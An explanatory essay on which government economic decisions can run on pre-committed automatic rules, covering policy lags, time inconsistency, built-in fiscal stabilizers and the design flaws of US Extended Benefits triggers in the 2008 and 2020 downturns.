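# Which government decisions can safely run on pre-committed automatic rules

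## What an automatic rule is and why governments bind themselves

An automatic rule is one that a government sets in advance and that then changes a tax, payment, limit or permission without a new decision by officials or legislators. Extended Benefits, part of the US unemployment insurance system, is a typical case. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, but only for a limited number of weeks. Extended Benefits provides further weeks in any state where the unemployment rate exceeds certain thresholds, and these stop as conditions improve (Boushey, Nunn and colleagues, *The Damage Done by Recessions and How to Respond*, 2019). In some cases they stop once unemployment is no longer getting worse, so a state can lose the extra weeks while many of its people are still out of work.

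Extended Benefits has the parts that most automatic rules have. The measured variable is the state's unemployment rate. The trigger, the condition that switches the rule on or off, is a rate above the threshold. The formula, which turns the measurement into an amount, gives the number of extra weeks. The policy lever, the thing the government changes, is how long a person can draw benefits. The override is the way people can set the result aside or add to it. To override Extended Benefits, Congress has to pass another law, as it did after 2007 when it set up a separate program, Emergency Unemployment Compensation, alongside the automatic one.

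The alternative to such a rule is discretion, which means deciding case by case with the information available at the time. Rules and discretion are both forms of actuation, which means moving a policy lever rather than advising or forecasting.

Some automatic rules need no national trigger. When a worker's income falls, the tax bill falls with it, and the household may qualify for food assistance. A tax or benefit that cushions a downturn in this way, because it depends on each person's income or job, is a built-in stabilizer. Extended Benefits is a triggered stabilizer, which is extra support that a statistic switches on. A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt, spending or revenue. Automatic rules of this kind can make a downturn worse. Most American states have to balance their budgets every year, and after 2008 they did it mainly by cutting spending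 on areas such as education, health care and the pay of their own employees, according to Boushey and colleagues. The balanced-budget rule was therefore procyclical, meaning that it deepened the slump. A policy that an AI system has learned from data or simulation, without anyone writing down the formula, is at the far end of the range.

### Delay

The oldest economic argument for deciding in advance is that deciding takes time. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, proposed to run almost all American fiscal and monetary policy on automatic rules. Congress would choose public services on their merits, set tax rates and benefits to suit an economy at reasonably full employment, and then leave them alone over the business cycle. In a slump, tax receipts would fall and benefit payments would rise, and the government would cover the resulting deficit by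 creating money. The scheme still required one discretionary decision, about what level of national income counted as full employment, which Friedman expected to be made again every five or ten years.

To compare this with discretion, Friedman split the delay in any policy into three lags: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects.

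| Kind of action | Need to recognition | Recognition to action | Action to effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic changes in taxes and benefits | None | Negligible, if well administered | About as long as for a tax change |
| Central bank decisions | Some delay | Very short | Probably the longest |
| New tax laws | Some delay | Considerable | Intermediate |
| New government purchases | Some delay | Longest | Probably the shortest |

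Friedman concluded that the total lag is longer for discretionary tax or monetary changes than for automatic ones. He thought it was probably longer for discretionary purchases too, since their quick effect hardly makes up for their slow start. His argument is slightly inconsistent, because he wrote that all three lags are longer for a discretionary tax change just after saying that the last one is about the same length. He also admitted that much of the analysis was conjecture and that there was no trustworthy evidence on the last lag, which automatic rules share. If that lag is long and variable, the money may arrive when recovery is already under way, in which case even an automatic rule makes economic swings bigger.

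The American stimulus of 2009 shows how long the delay can be. The recession began in December 2007, and President Obama signed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act fourteen months later, on February 17, 2009. (Discretion is not always that slow. Congress acted faster in early 2008, when it approved a round of direct payments.) Spending the money then took more time, and transfers went out faster than purchases, which matches Friedman's ordering. The figures that Boushey and colleagues reproduce show $270.5 billion of public investment under the act through 2013, of which only $25.1 billion, or 9 percent, went out in fiscal year 2009. For aid to individuals, the share was 29 percent.

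The extent of the harm from the delay is less clear. Unemployment stayed high for years, so the late money still reached people who needed it. Boushey and colleagues criticize the stimulus for being too small and too short, and note that overall fiscal policy turned contractionary after 2011, while unemployment was still elevated. Legislators can mistime the end of support as easily as the start, and a trigger that starts and stops support based on a measured condition addresses both problems.

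### Promises that stop being worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that officials could do worse than a fixed rule even if there were no lags, they knew exactly what their actions would do, and they wanted only what was best for society. This is because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. A plan that is best when the government announces it may no longer be best once people have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency.

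Patents were one of their examples, which some invented figures can illustrate. A firm spends $60 million developing a drug because the government has promised it a patent worth $80 million in profit before development costs. Buyers gain another $50 million at the patent price, so society is $70 million better off after the cost of development. This is the best plan available. But once the drug exists, the $60 million is already spent. If the government now cancels the patent, rivals drive the price down, the firm's profit disappears and the buyers' gain rises to $160 million. From that point on, society gets $160 million if the government breaks its promise and $130 million if it keeps it, so a well-meaning official breaks it. The next firm sees this and develops nothing, and society loses the $70 million that each new drug would have brought.

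Nobody even has to be fooled first. In another of Kydland and Prescott's cases the government would prefer that no one built houses on a flood plain. Say that 100 families could build there, that each values a riverside house at $20,000 more than one on higher ground, and that without a levee each house would suffer $50,000 of damage. A levee costs the public $4 million. If the families believed that no levee would ever come, they would all build uphill. But they can see that 100 houses by the river would face the government with $5 million of damage, and that the levee would then be the cheaper choice. So they build, and the levee follows. Society has spent $4 million to give people $2 million worth of river views. (One family alone could not bring this about. It takes more than 80 houses to justify the levee, so each family also has to expect the others to come.)

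The general argument fits in two lines. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in periods 1 and 2, let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, and let S be the social objective that the government is trying to maximize. People's choices depend on policy through functions X₁ and X₂. When period 2 arrives, x₁ is history, so the official chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

Someone planning the whole sequence at the start would add a further term to the left-hand side:

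∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

When a government chooses policy afresh each period, it ignores how tomorrow's policy affects today's behavior. This does no damage if there is no such effect or if the behavior doesn't matter. For example, a dam operator can decide each day whether to open the gates, because the river's flow doesn't depend on what anyone expects the operator to do. But inventors, savers and banks act on what they expect, so the policy a government would choose afresh differs from the one it would commit to in advance.

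Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model unemployment is u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expected. If people understand that the government is tempted to do this, they expect higher inflation from the start. The country then has higher inflation, but unemployment still averages u*. Stokey (2003) stressed in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this problem doesn't require a conflict of interest and arises even in a society of identical households.

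As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott suggested rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and hard to change except in an emergency. Congress might, for instance, let a new fiscal or monetary rule take effect only after two years. That delay is longer than the 2007–9 recession, which lasted 18 months, so a great deal depends on who may declare an emergency and what consequences they face for doing so.

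Delay and time inconsistency call for different remedies. A very fast official can solve delay, as can a rule that legislators are free to rewrite next week. But a fast official makes time inconsistency worse, and only a rule that is hard to break will help with it. Extended Benefits mainly addresses delay.

### What discretion is good for

No rule covers every situation. Boushey and colleagues point out that recent American recessions had different causes. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to stop inflation in the early 1980s, a stock market bubble burst before the 2001 recession, and weaknesses in housing and finance led to the one that began in 2007. The response to that last recession included new requirements for mortgage lenders. A trigger tied to unemployment can send out money, but it can't change mortgage rules.

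Officials may also know things that the data do not yet show. In March 2020, governors who ordered businesses to close knew that layoffs would follow. Congress passed its main relief law, the CARES Act, on March 27, before the monthly unemployment rate had shown any rise. In Friedman's scheme, the first lag can be negative for discretionary policy if someone forecasts accurately, but he dismissed this possibility because of forecasters' record. A government that has just closed restaurants, however, can expect layoffs because of its own order, and in this case discretionary action came sooner than any trigger that waited for the monthly figure would have allowed.

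GAO's *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, drew on the research literature and 21 expert interviews. It found that automatic support works best when it is timely, temporary, targeted and predictable, but that triggers are hard to design, partly because the state of the economy is difficult to judge in real time. It also found that discretion lets policymakers fit their help to the circumstances if they act soon enough.

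None of this refutes Kydland and Prescott's argument. The freedom that lets an official respond to a surprise also lets the official cancel the patent, and it can be hard to write a law that allows the first but prevents the second.

### Which tasks to hand over

Legal scholars face a similar choice when they ask how precisely to write a law. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable only after the driver has acted. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more each time a person has to interpret one or a judge has to apply it. A rule that costs D more to write and saves s on every case therefore pays for itself once there are more than D/s cases. If drafting costs an extra $1 million and each case costs $200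 less, the rule breaks even at 5,000 cases. A benefits office reaches that number quickly, but a government will never have to decide 5,000 times whether to rescue its largest bank.

Kaplow also separated two questions that people often confuse: whether a law's content is set before or after the event, and whether the law is simple or complex. A formula with forty variables is still a rule if it is set in advance. Crude rules cover some conduct they were not aimed at and miss some that they were meant to cover. A complex formula may fit individual cases better, but it will be harder to check.

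Alan Blinder, an economist who had moved from the White House staff to the vice chairmanship of the Federal Reserve in 1994, asked in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) why Congress leaves interest rates to independent experts but keeps taxes for itself. He argued that experts have the better claim when a decision depends more on technical judgment than on values, and when good results require patience that elections discourage. He found it harder to say who should make decisions that help some groups and hurt others, rather than affecting most citizens alike. Interest groups do the most damage in these cases, which favors experts, but choosing winners and losers is a value judgment, which favors elected politicians. Blinder called this a genuine dilemma and did not resolve it.

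He thought taxes and interest rates were much alike on the first two counts, and he sketched an independent tax authority whose goals Congress would set. He compared such delegation to Ulysses tied to the mast, with the condition that "Delegated authority must be retrievable." He conceded that evidence on policy is rarely conclusive and that experts have ideologies too. Nearly thirty years later, writing for the IMF (2026), he added that economists' time horizons are often too long for politics, because they study where the economy will settle after everyone has adjusted.

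Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) models how much effort each kind of policymaker puts into a task. A policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and random noise, and outsiders see only the total. The bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to future employers and professional peers, while the politician wants only to do well enough to be reelected. If A is the variance of ability and N is the variance of the noise, the reward for a little more effort is A/(A + N) for the bureaucrat and 1/√(2π(A + N)) for the politician. With N set at 1, a simple task on which people differ little in ability (A = 0.25) gives rewards of 0.20 for the bureaucrat and 0.36 for the politician, so the politician tries harder. On a difficult task (A = 4), the rewards are 0.80 and 0.18, so the bureaucrat tries harder. When ability varies widely, good results are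 better evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat gains more from effort, while the politician's reelection depends more on luck and less on effort.

The results differ for redistribution. In the model, three voters share a cake, and a politician who needs two votes splits it between two of them and leaves the third with nothing. Voters choosing in advance would prefer a bureaucrat who could be instructed, and trusted, to divide it fairly. If the bureaucrat's division would be arbitrary, voters who dislike risk prefer the politician. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study of India, where an independent commission that shared out revenue among the states by set criteria did so more equitably than a second commission made up of politicians. But politicians in the model never delegate the division, because controlling it helps them stay in office. Blinder's account of military base closures doesn't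 fit this result well. Congress gladly let a commission draw up the list of bases and kept only a single vote on the whole list, because there were only losses to distribute.

Alesina and Tabellini's companion paper adds that politicians do better where flexibility is valuable and where losers need compensation. But all of this work compares one kind of person with another, and a formula has no career to protect and makes no effort. The lessons that apply to automatic rules are those about the nature of the task, above all whether anyone can write down in advance what a good and fair result would be.

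We can use these arguments to draw up five tests of whether a decision suits an automatic rule, though none of the authors proposes the list in this form. The last column shows how Extended Benefits fares on each test.

| Test | Question | Argument behind it | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Does a published number track what the government wants? | Alesina and Tabellini on clear instructions; Kydland and Prescott on visible departures | Largely: state unemployment rates are regular and public, though they arrive late |
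| Frequent repetition | Does the decision recur often enough to repay the drafting and expose mistakes? | Kaplow on costs | Partly: there are many states, but the country had only seven recessions in fifty years |
| Costly delay | Does waiting for a decision do real harm? | Friedman on lags | Yes: people run out of benefits |
| Reversible error | Can people undo a wrong move at tolerable cost? | Blinder on retrievable authority | Mostly: extra weeks cost money, but a household that wrongly loses them may not recover |
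| Little dispute over who gains | Have people settled who should win and lose? | Blinder and Alesina and Tabellini on redistribution | Largely: the law fixes eligibility beforehand |

The answers are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Rescuing a failing bank is urgent, but it is also rare, hard to undo and bitterly disputed. Time inconsistency is somewhat separate from the list, because a government may have good reason to bind itself even when nothing is urgent, as with patents, which need a binding promise.

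### The shocks of 2008 and 2020

The first of the two major tests of these rules began in American housing and finance. House prices fell, mortgage losses spread through banks in the United States and Europe, and lenders almost everywhere pulled back after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The American recession ran from December 2007 to June 2009, but unemployment did not peak until October 2009, when it reached 10 percent, double the 2007 rate. Output fell by 4.1 percent in total, compared with 0.3 to 3.7 percent in the previous ten recessions, according to the figures in Boushey and colleagues, and business investment fell by 21 percent. Recovery took even longer, and unemployment fell back below 5 percent only in late 2016. The share of the labor force out of work for 27 weeks or more rose from 0.9 to 4.4 percent and did not return to its starting level until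 2018.

The shock of 2020 came from outside the economy. As a new coronavirus spread around the world, people stayed at home and governments ordered businesses to close, which cut both spending and the capacity to produce. American unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to almost 15 percent in April as some 22 million jobs disappeared. Output fell by roughly a tenth in half a year. Yet the recession officially lasted only two months, the shortest on record, and unemployment was below 7 percent by the end of the year. Losses were very uneven, with restaurants and travel nearly stopped while many office workers kept working from home. Demand then recovered faster than supply, the opposite of the problem in the long slump after 2008, and by mid-2022 American consumer prices were rising at about 9 percent a year.

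## Taxes and benefits that adjust without a trigger

Built-in stabilizers work one household at a time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a single parent of two earns $4,000 a month and pays $500 of it in tax, which leaves $3,500 to live on. If the parent loses the job, the tax stops too, and because American employers take tax out of each paycheck, the parent doesn't have to apply for this relief. Unemployment insurance takes longer, because the parent has to file a claim and the state has to check why the job ended and whether recent wages were high enough. The state then pays a share of those wages, up to a weekly maximum. For a typical worker the share is about half, according to Fortune (2020), so this family gets $2,000 a month. It may now also qualify for food aid from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). SNAP pays a maximum amount for each household size, minus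 30 percent of the household's income after some deductions, so a family already in the program gets $30 more for each $100 of such income it loses. If this family gets $300 from SNAP, it has $2,300 a month to live on, which is $1,200 less than before, even though it lost $4,000 in wages.

Economists measure this cushion with the income stabilization coefficient. Market income is what people receive from work, business and property before taxes and benefits, and disposable income is what they have afterwards. The coefficient is

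τ = 1 − (change in disposable income ÷ change in market income).

If market income falls by 1,000 and disposable income by 620, τ is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so taxes and benefits have absorbed 38 percent of the loss. For the family above, τ is 0.70, of which lower taxes account for 0.125, unemployment insurance for 0.50 and food aid for 0.075. The share absorbed also falls over time, because regular unemployment benefits last 26 weeks or less in most states. If the parent is still out of work when they stop, and food aid then rises to $800, τ drops to 0.325.

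Someone who keeps a job but loses hours relies mostly on the tax system to cushion the loss. A flat tax of 30 percent absorbs 30 percent of any loss. A progressive tax absorbs a larger share than the person's average tax rate, because the income people lose first is taxed at their highest rate.

### How much of a shock it absorbs

A country's accounts mix automatic changes with the effects of new laws and people's own reactions, so they don't show the coefficient directly. *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2010) instead simulated two income shocks, using household survey data and computer models of the tax and benefit rules in 19 EU countries and the United States. In the first, every household's market income fell by 5 percent. In the second, just enough people lost their jobs to lower total income by 5 percent, and everyone else was unaffected.

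| Shock | Share absorbed, EU | Share absorbed, US |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's income falls by 5 percent | 38% | 32% |
| Job losses lower total income by 5 percent | 47% | 34% |

The gap in the first row is smaller than Europe's reputation for generosity suggests, because American income tax is fairly progressive. The gap widens in the second row because benefits absorb 19 percent of the unemployment shock in Europe but only 7 percent in the United States. The American figure is also far below the invented family's 70 percent, mainly because many people without work receive no unemployment benefits.

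Protecting incomes doesn't protect spending to the same extent. A household with savings may buy much the same things whether or not its tax bill falls, and the extra money affects spending most among people who can't borrow. The three economists estimate the effect on demand at up to 30 percent of the shock in the EU and up to 20 percent in the United States. Even the income figures are probably somewhat high, because the models assume that everyone who qualifies for a benefit claims and receives it.

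### How new laws can cancel a stabilizer

The figures above assume that a government leaves its tax and benefit rules unchanged. After 2009, many European governments raised taxes and cut benefits during a slump, under pressure from lenders and European budget rules. Dolls, Fuest and colleagues (2020), in *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, measured the effect of these changes for 2007–2014. Their second coefficient, θ, compares what households pay and receive after a 5 percent income shock under this year's rules with what they paid and received before the shock under last year's rules. If the rules haven't changed, θ equals τ. A tax cut during the slump makes θ larger than τ, and a tax rise makes it smaller. If θ is negative, the government takes more from households after their incomes fall than it did before.

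The euro-area averages, in percent, were as follows.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules left alone (τ) | 38 | 38 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| With that year's changes (θ) | 48 | 56 | 38 | 24 | 30 | 37 | 46 |

In 2011, the standing rules would have absorbed about €390 of a €1,000 loss, but new taxes and benefit cuts took back €150, leaving €240. In Greece, θ reached −93 percent in the worst year, meaning a household that lost €100 of market income lost another €93 to the government. In Latvia, θ reached −72 percent in 2010.

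θ is always calculated by applying a hypothetical 5 percent shock to households as they were in 2007, and its size depends on that choice. The 15-point gap in 2011 corresponds to new taxes and benefit cuts worth about 0.75 percent of household market income. With a 10 percent shock, the same measures would have produced a gap of only 7.5 points. The Greek figure therefore shows how severe the government's measures were for households, but it doesn't mean that Greek families actually lost €193 for every €100.

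The top row of the table shows τ rising throughout the crisis. Greece's went from 33 percent in 2007 to 40 percent in 2014. Higher tax rates take a larger share of each extra euro earned, so they also absorb a larger share of each euro lost in future. Raising taxes during a slump therefore cushions the next one better, although it makes the current one worse.

Budget totals can hide all this. Ireland's deficit grew sharply in 2009, which looks like support for the economy, but much of the money went to rescuing banks. Meanwhile the government was raising income taxes and social contributions, and θ for Irish households was −20 percent.

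A built-in stabilizer is an ordinary law that a legislature can undo with another, so it does not protect against the kind of broken promise that worried Kydland and Prescott. It does change the default, because support continues until someone acts to remove it.

### Two American slumps

The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* estimates how much of each year's U.S. deficit comes from the business cycle. The office ties tax revenue to the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy could produce without rising inflation. It ties spending on unemployment insurance, SNAP and Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to how far unemployment is from its normal rate. The estimates exclude anything Congress adds during a slump.

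Automatic stabilizers added about $1.1 trillion to federal deficits in fiscal years 2009 through 2012, or 7 percent of annual output before the crisis, according to *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession* (Dynan and Elmendorf 2025). That was close to the $1.27 trillion cost of the main stimulus laws. In 2020 and 2021, the stabilizers added only about $450 billion, or 2 percent of output, while discretionary aid was more than ten times larger.

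Duration partly explains the contrast. The first figure covers four years and the second covers two, so the averages are about $275 billion and $225 billion a year. Stabilizers pay out for as long as a slump lasts, and the 2020 slump was very short. Their persistence was their great advantage after 2008. They provided about another $700 billion from 2013 through 2017, when Congress had largely moved on. In 2020 Congress acted within weeks and on an enormous scale, and by supporting incomes and jobs it also reduced the gaps that the stabilizers respond to.

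Another reason is that extra money supports an economy less when shops are closed and households spend less of their income. Bouabdallah, Checherita-Westphal and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic fiscal stabilisers in the euro area and the COVID-19 crisis*, tested this at the European Central Bank by lowering the share of income that households spend in their models. The stabilizers offset about 20 percent of a fall in output in its first year under normal conditions, and about 17 percent under lockdown. When only taxes and transfers were counted, the stabilizers lost almost a quarter of their effectiveness. The exercise was rough, but it suggests that the stabilizers still worked during lockdowns, though less well.

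The size of the shock probably mattered more. If the tax and benefit system absorbs a third of a loss, households bear the other two thirds, and in the spring of 2020 that would have been ruinous for millions of people whom the government had told to stay at home. Europe, with stronger stabilizers, leaned on them more. Bouabdallah and colleagues cite a forecast in which they accounted for 2.8 percentage points of a euro-area deficit of 8.5 percent of output in 2020. (That figure isn't comparable with the American one, because most of it is public spending that simply didn't fall when output did.)

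It is harder to establish how much the American stabilizers helped the people who relied on them. GAO reviewed the research in 2023 and found that programs of this kind reduced poverty and improved nutrition in recent downturns, but few studies separated the effects of the automatic part from the effects of what Congress had added.

### Getting the money out in 2020

Friedman expected almost no delay in automatic changes if they were well administered. The tax side met that condition in 2020, since an employer who pays no wages withholds no tax, but unemployment insurance did not. More than six million people filed new claims in the last week of March, while the previous weekly record, set in 1982, was below 700,000. In late April the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported an "unprecedented backlog" in California and other states.

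Many people who had lost their income weren't eligible for regular unemployment insurance, which excludes most self-employed people and gig workers, as well as employees whose work history is too short. Congress created a temporary program for them, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, but state offices had to build a new claims process for it while they were already overwhelmed. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2022) concluded that such problems kept some people from getting the expanded benefits and so reduced the boost to the economy.

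The computers also limited what Congress could offer. In March 2020 it wanted to replace the lost wages of people who couldn't look for work, and the natural way was to pay each person a set percentage of their old wage. But more than half the states still ran their systems on decades-old mainframes, according to The Express Tribune, and in 2009 many had needed a separate payment system just to add $25 a week. The Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020) recounted a few months later that states had told senators they would need six to eight months to cap benefits at each person's previous pay. The committee had little sympathy for the supplement, since 47 Republicans had voted for the cap, but it too accepted that a flat sum was quicker to set up. Congress chose $600 a week because that amount, added to the average state benefit, roughly matched the average wage.

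A flat sum that is right on average is wrong for most individuals. If the state pays half a worker's old wage and a supplement adds $600 a week, anyone who earned less than $1,200 a week receives more than their old wage. Someone who had earned $500 would get $850, or 170 percent of the old wage. Someone who had earned $2,000 would get at most 80 percent, and usually less because of the state's maximum benefit. In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) calculated that the median eligible worker received 145 percent of previous pay. After they accounted for taxes and lost benefits such as employer health insurance, the median was still 134 percent, and 69 percent of eligible workers were better off than before.

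Whether this did much harm is disputed. Michele Evermore of the National Employment Law Project told Fortune that she saw the $600 almost more as a public health measure than a financial payment, because it let people stay at home. Dynan and Elmendorf cite a 2021 study that found the larger benefits raised unemployment and slowed the return to work. The two views are compatible, since discouraging work was useful during the first lockdowns but harmful once employers were hiring. The payment could not adjust to that change because Congress had set it to end on July 31, 2020, whatever the state of the labor market. When it expired, the median worker's benefits fell by an amount equal to nearly 90 percent of their old wage, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Analysis Finds Massive Drop in Wage Replacement Rates*.

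Brookings' *Recession Remedies* (2022) proposed that the federal government supply the technology for states to pay unemployment benefits equal to any chosen share of wages. Such systems have to exist before a slump starts, because the law could change in a week but states could not update their software that quickly.

### The 2025 changes to food aid and Medicaid

The strength of most built-in stabilizers depends on decisions that lawmakers made for other reasons. Hungary adopted a flat income tax after 2007, and by 2014 its τ, the share of a fall in income that taxes and benefits absorb, had dropped from 53 to 37 percent. Dolls and colleagues found no larger change in any country. American lawmakers also weakened stabilizers in July 2025, when they passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that tightened the conditions for SNAP and Medicaid.

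SNAP has long limited most adults without dependent children to three months of food aid in three years unless they work or train for about 80 hours a month. The 2025 act extended this limit to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. It also made the limit harder to lift in a downturn. States could previously get a waiver for areas with too few jobs, and one way to qualify was to meet the conditions for extended unemployment benefits. Now, outside Alaska and Hawaii, an area qualifies only if its unemployment rate is above 10 percent, a level the national average did not exceed even at its peak in 2009.

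The act also moves costs to the states. The federal government used to pay for all SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs. States' share of administrative costs has already gone up from half to three quarters. In a recession, a state's food aid bill will therefore rise just when falling tax revenue and balanced-budget rules are forcing cuts. Error rates may well rise if offices are swamped with claims, as they were in 2020.

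For Medicaid, the act requires most adults who gained coverage under the 2010 health care law to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, starting by January 2027 unless a state obtains more time. A person who loses a job loses the most common way to qualify, just when employer insurance is also likely to end. States can request an exemption for any county where unemployment is at least 8 percent or at least 1.5 times the national rate, whichever is lower. When national unemployment is 4 percent, a county qualifies at 6 percent. If the national rate rises to 6 percent, the county needs 8 percent, so the exemption becomes harder to get as a slump spreads.

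## Payments switched on by a statistic

Built-in stabilizers respond the same way to a layoff in a boom as to one in a slump, although finding a new job takes much longer in a slump. A triggered stabilizer can correct for this, but it works only as well as the statistic that triggers it. The Extended Benefits program, which Congress created in 1970, has twice stopped paying large numbers of people while unemployment was still high, even though officials followed the rule.

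### The conditions for Extended Benefits

The program relies on two unemployment rates. The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits, and it comes from the states' weekly claims. The total unemployment rate, the one in the news, is the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job, and it comes from a monthly household survey. Most of the program's tests also include a look-back, which compares the rate with the same time of year in earlier years, so the rate has to be rising as well as high. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, list the tests now in force.

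| Test | Who uses it | Condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate with look-back | Every state | 13-week average of at least 5%, and at least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate alone | States that choose it | 13-week average of at least 6% | 13 |
| Total rate | States that choose it | Three-month average of at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate one or two years earlier | 13 |
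| Total rate, upper tier | The same states | Three-month average of at least 8%, with the same look-back | 20 in all |

If I(t) is the 13-week average of the insured rate in week t, the look-back in the first row is

I(t) ÷ ½[I(t − 52) + I(t − 104)] ≥ 1.2.

If a state's insured rate is 5.4 percent now and was 3 percent a year ago and 3.6 percent two years ago, the two earlier rates average 3.3 percent. The ratio is 5.4 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.64, so the state passes easily.

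The extra weeks end when the state no longer meets any of its tests for starting them, but they stay available for at least 13 weeks. Once they end, they can't start again for another 13 weeks, even if layoffs surge.

States have followed these rules almost exactly. Acosta and colleagues wrote a program that calculates whether each state should have been paying, using the figures available at the time. For 1976 to 2022, its results differed from what the states did in only 52 of 125,970 state-weeks, usually because a state had started or stopped paying slightly too early or too late. The failures described below therefore came from how the rules were designed.

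States' choice of tests is much less automatic. The federal government normally pays half the cost of Extended Benefits, and by 2007 only 11 states had adopted the test based on the total rate. Many more adopted it in 2009, when Congress took over the whole cost, and dropped it when the full funding ended. States did the same in the pandemic. Of the 202 changes that states made to their optional tests between 1981 and 2022, 85 percent were responses to federal funding. Politics also matters, since 10 of the 12 states that still didn't use the total rate in 2012 had given Barack Obama a below-median share of the vote in 2008. So in a deep recession, the trigger in many states depends on whether Congress has voted extra money, which brings back the delay that a trigger is meant to avoid.

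### When unemployment stays high

Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 5 to 9 percent and stays there. The look-back for the total rate compares the current 9 percent with the rates of earlier years, and the state passes if any comparison gives a ratio of at least 1.1.

| Year at 9% | Rates one, two and three years earlier | Two-year look-back | Three-year look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.8, on | 1.8, on |
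| Second | 9%, 5%, 5% | 1.8, on | 1.8, on |
| Third | 9%, 9%, 5% | 1.0, off | 1.8, on |
| Fourth | 9%, 9%, 9% | 1.0, off | 1.0, off |

In the third year the state loses its extra weeks, though jobs are as scarce as they were in the first. It also fails the insured rate's look-back test that year, because that ratio falls to 1.0 too.

Without the look-back, states that have high unemployment even in good years could draw extended benefits more or less permanently. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) cites research that gives another reason for the insured-rate version. Weekly claims rise and fall with the seasons, and comparing each week with the same week of earlier years was cheaper than seasonally adjusting the data. But because the look-back tests whether unemployment is rising, it can't distinguish a recovery from a slump that has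 stopped getting worse.

By late 2010 this was about to happen across much of the country. That December, Congress let states add a third year to the comparison, as in the last column of the table, and the option stayed in force through 2013. (Congress offered a similar option for the insured rate, but Acosta and colleagues found that it never changed a state's status.) The extra year only postponed the problem. California had qualified in March 2009 with a total rate of 9.7 percent. In May 2012 its rate was 10.9 percent, but Extended Benefits ended for nearly 100,000 Californians because that was no longer at least 10 percent above the rate in any of the three previous years.

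The timing is especially odd because the look-back tends to withdraw the extra weeks when they do the least damage to employment. Critics worry that extra weeks raise unemployment by making people search less hard for work. Acosta and colleagues found that a 13-week extension raised a state's unemployment rate by 0.28 percentage points where benefits would otherwise last less than 60 weeks. Where benefits already lasted longer, as in much of the country after 2008, the effect was about zero, since few people stay on benefits that long.

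### When claimants drop out of the count

California's insured rate should have kept the benefits going in 2012, because the 6 percent test has no look-back. The official rate was only 3.89 percent because it excluded everyone who had used up regular benefits and moved on to an extension. Including them raises the rate to about 7.56 percent, and Bell and colleagues calculate that this broader rate would have stayed above 6 percent until roughly September.

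Congress had excluded claimants on extended benefits from the insured unemployment rate in a 1981 budget act, which also raised the thresholds by a percentage point. The exclusion means that the rate can fall as people stay out of work longer. Suppose a state has a million covered workers and 60,000 of them are on regular benefits, so its insured rate is 6 percent. Six months later, nobody has found work, and 30,000 of them have moved to extended benefits. The insured rate is now 3 percent and the extension ends, even though all 60,000 were still drawing benefits.

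From the fall of 2020, Extended Benefits ended too early in many states because the insured rate left out people on extensions. Every state except South Dakota had switched the program on that year, mostly through the insured rate. Minnesota's program began in May. By late November its insured rate was down to 4.80 percent, just under the threshold, and the extra weeks ended on December 19 for the 25,302 people then drawing them. The rate would have been 7.41 percent and rising if it had included people on extensions. By April 2021, Bell and colleagues counted 33 states and territories where the program had ended, or was about to end, too early for this reason. More than 300,000 people had been drawing the benefits.

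It is hard to say how much these people lost. The count of them is probably too low in one respect, because it excludes those who would have reached Extended Benefits later. But many of those cut off could move to a separate federal extension, which Congress renewed in late December 2020 and lengthened in March. *Federal UI Hid the Shortcomings of State Extended Benefits* (Raderman, 2022) argues that the temporary programs worked well enough to hide the fault. It found that 18 states lost Extended Benefits early because they had never adopted the total-rate test. Their unemployment rate averaged 7.7 percent at the time, well above the 6.5 percent the test requires.

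When the temporary programs ended in September 2021, New Jersey could keep paying more than 100,000 long-term unemployed people because it used the total rate permanently. New York used that rate only when the federal government covered the whole cost, so benefits stopped for more than 650,000 people there, even though unemployment was 7.7 percent in New York and 7.2 percent in New Jersey.

### Speed and false alarms

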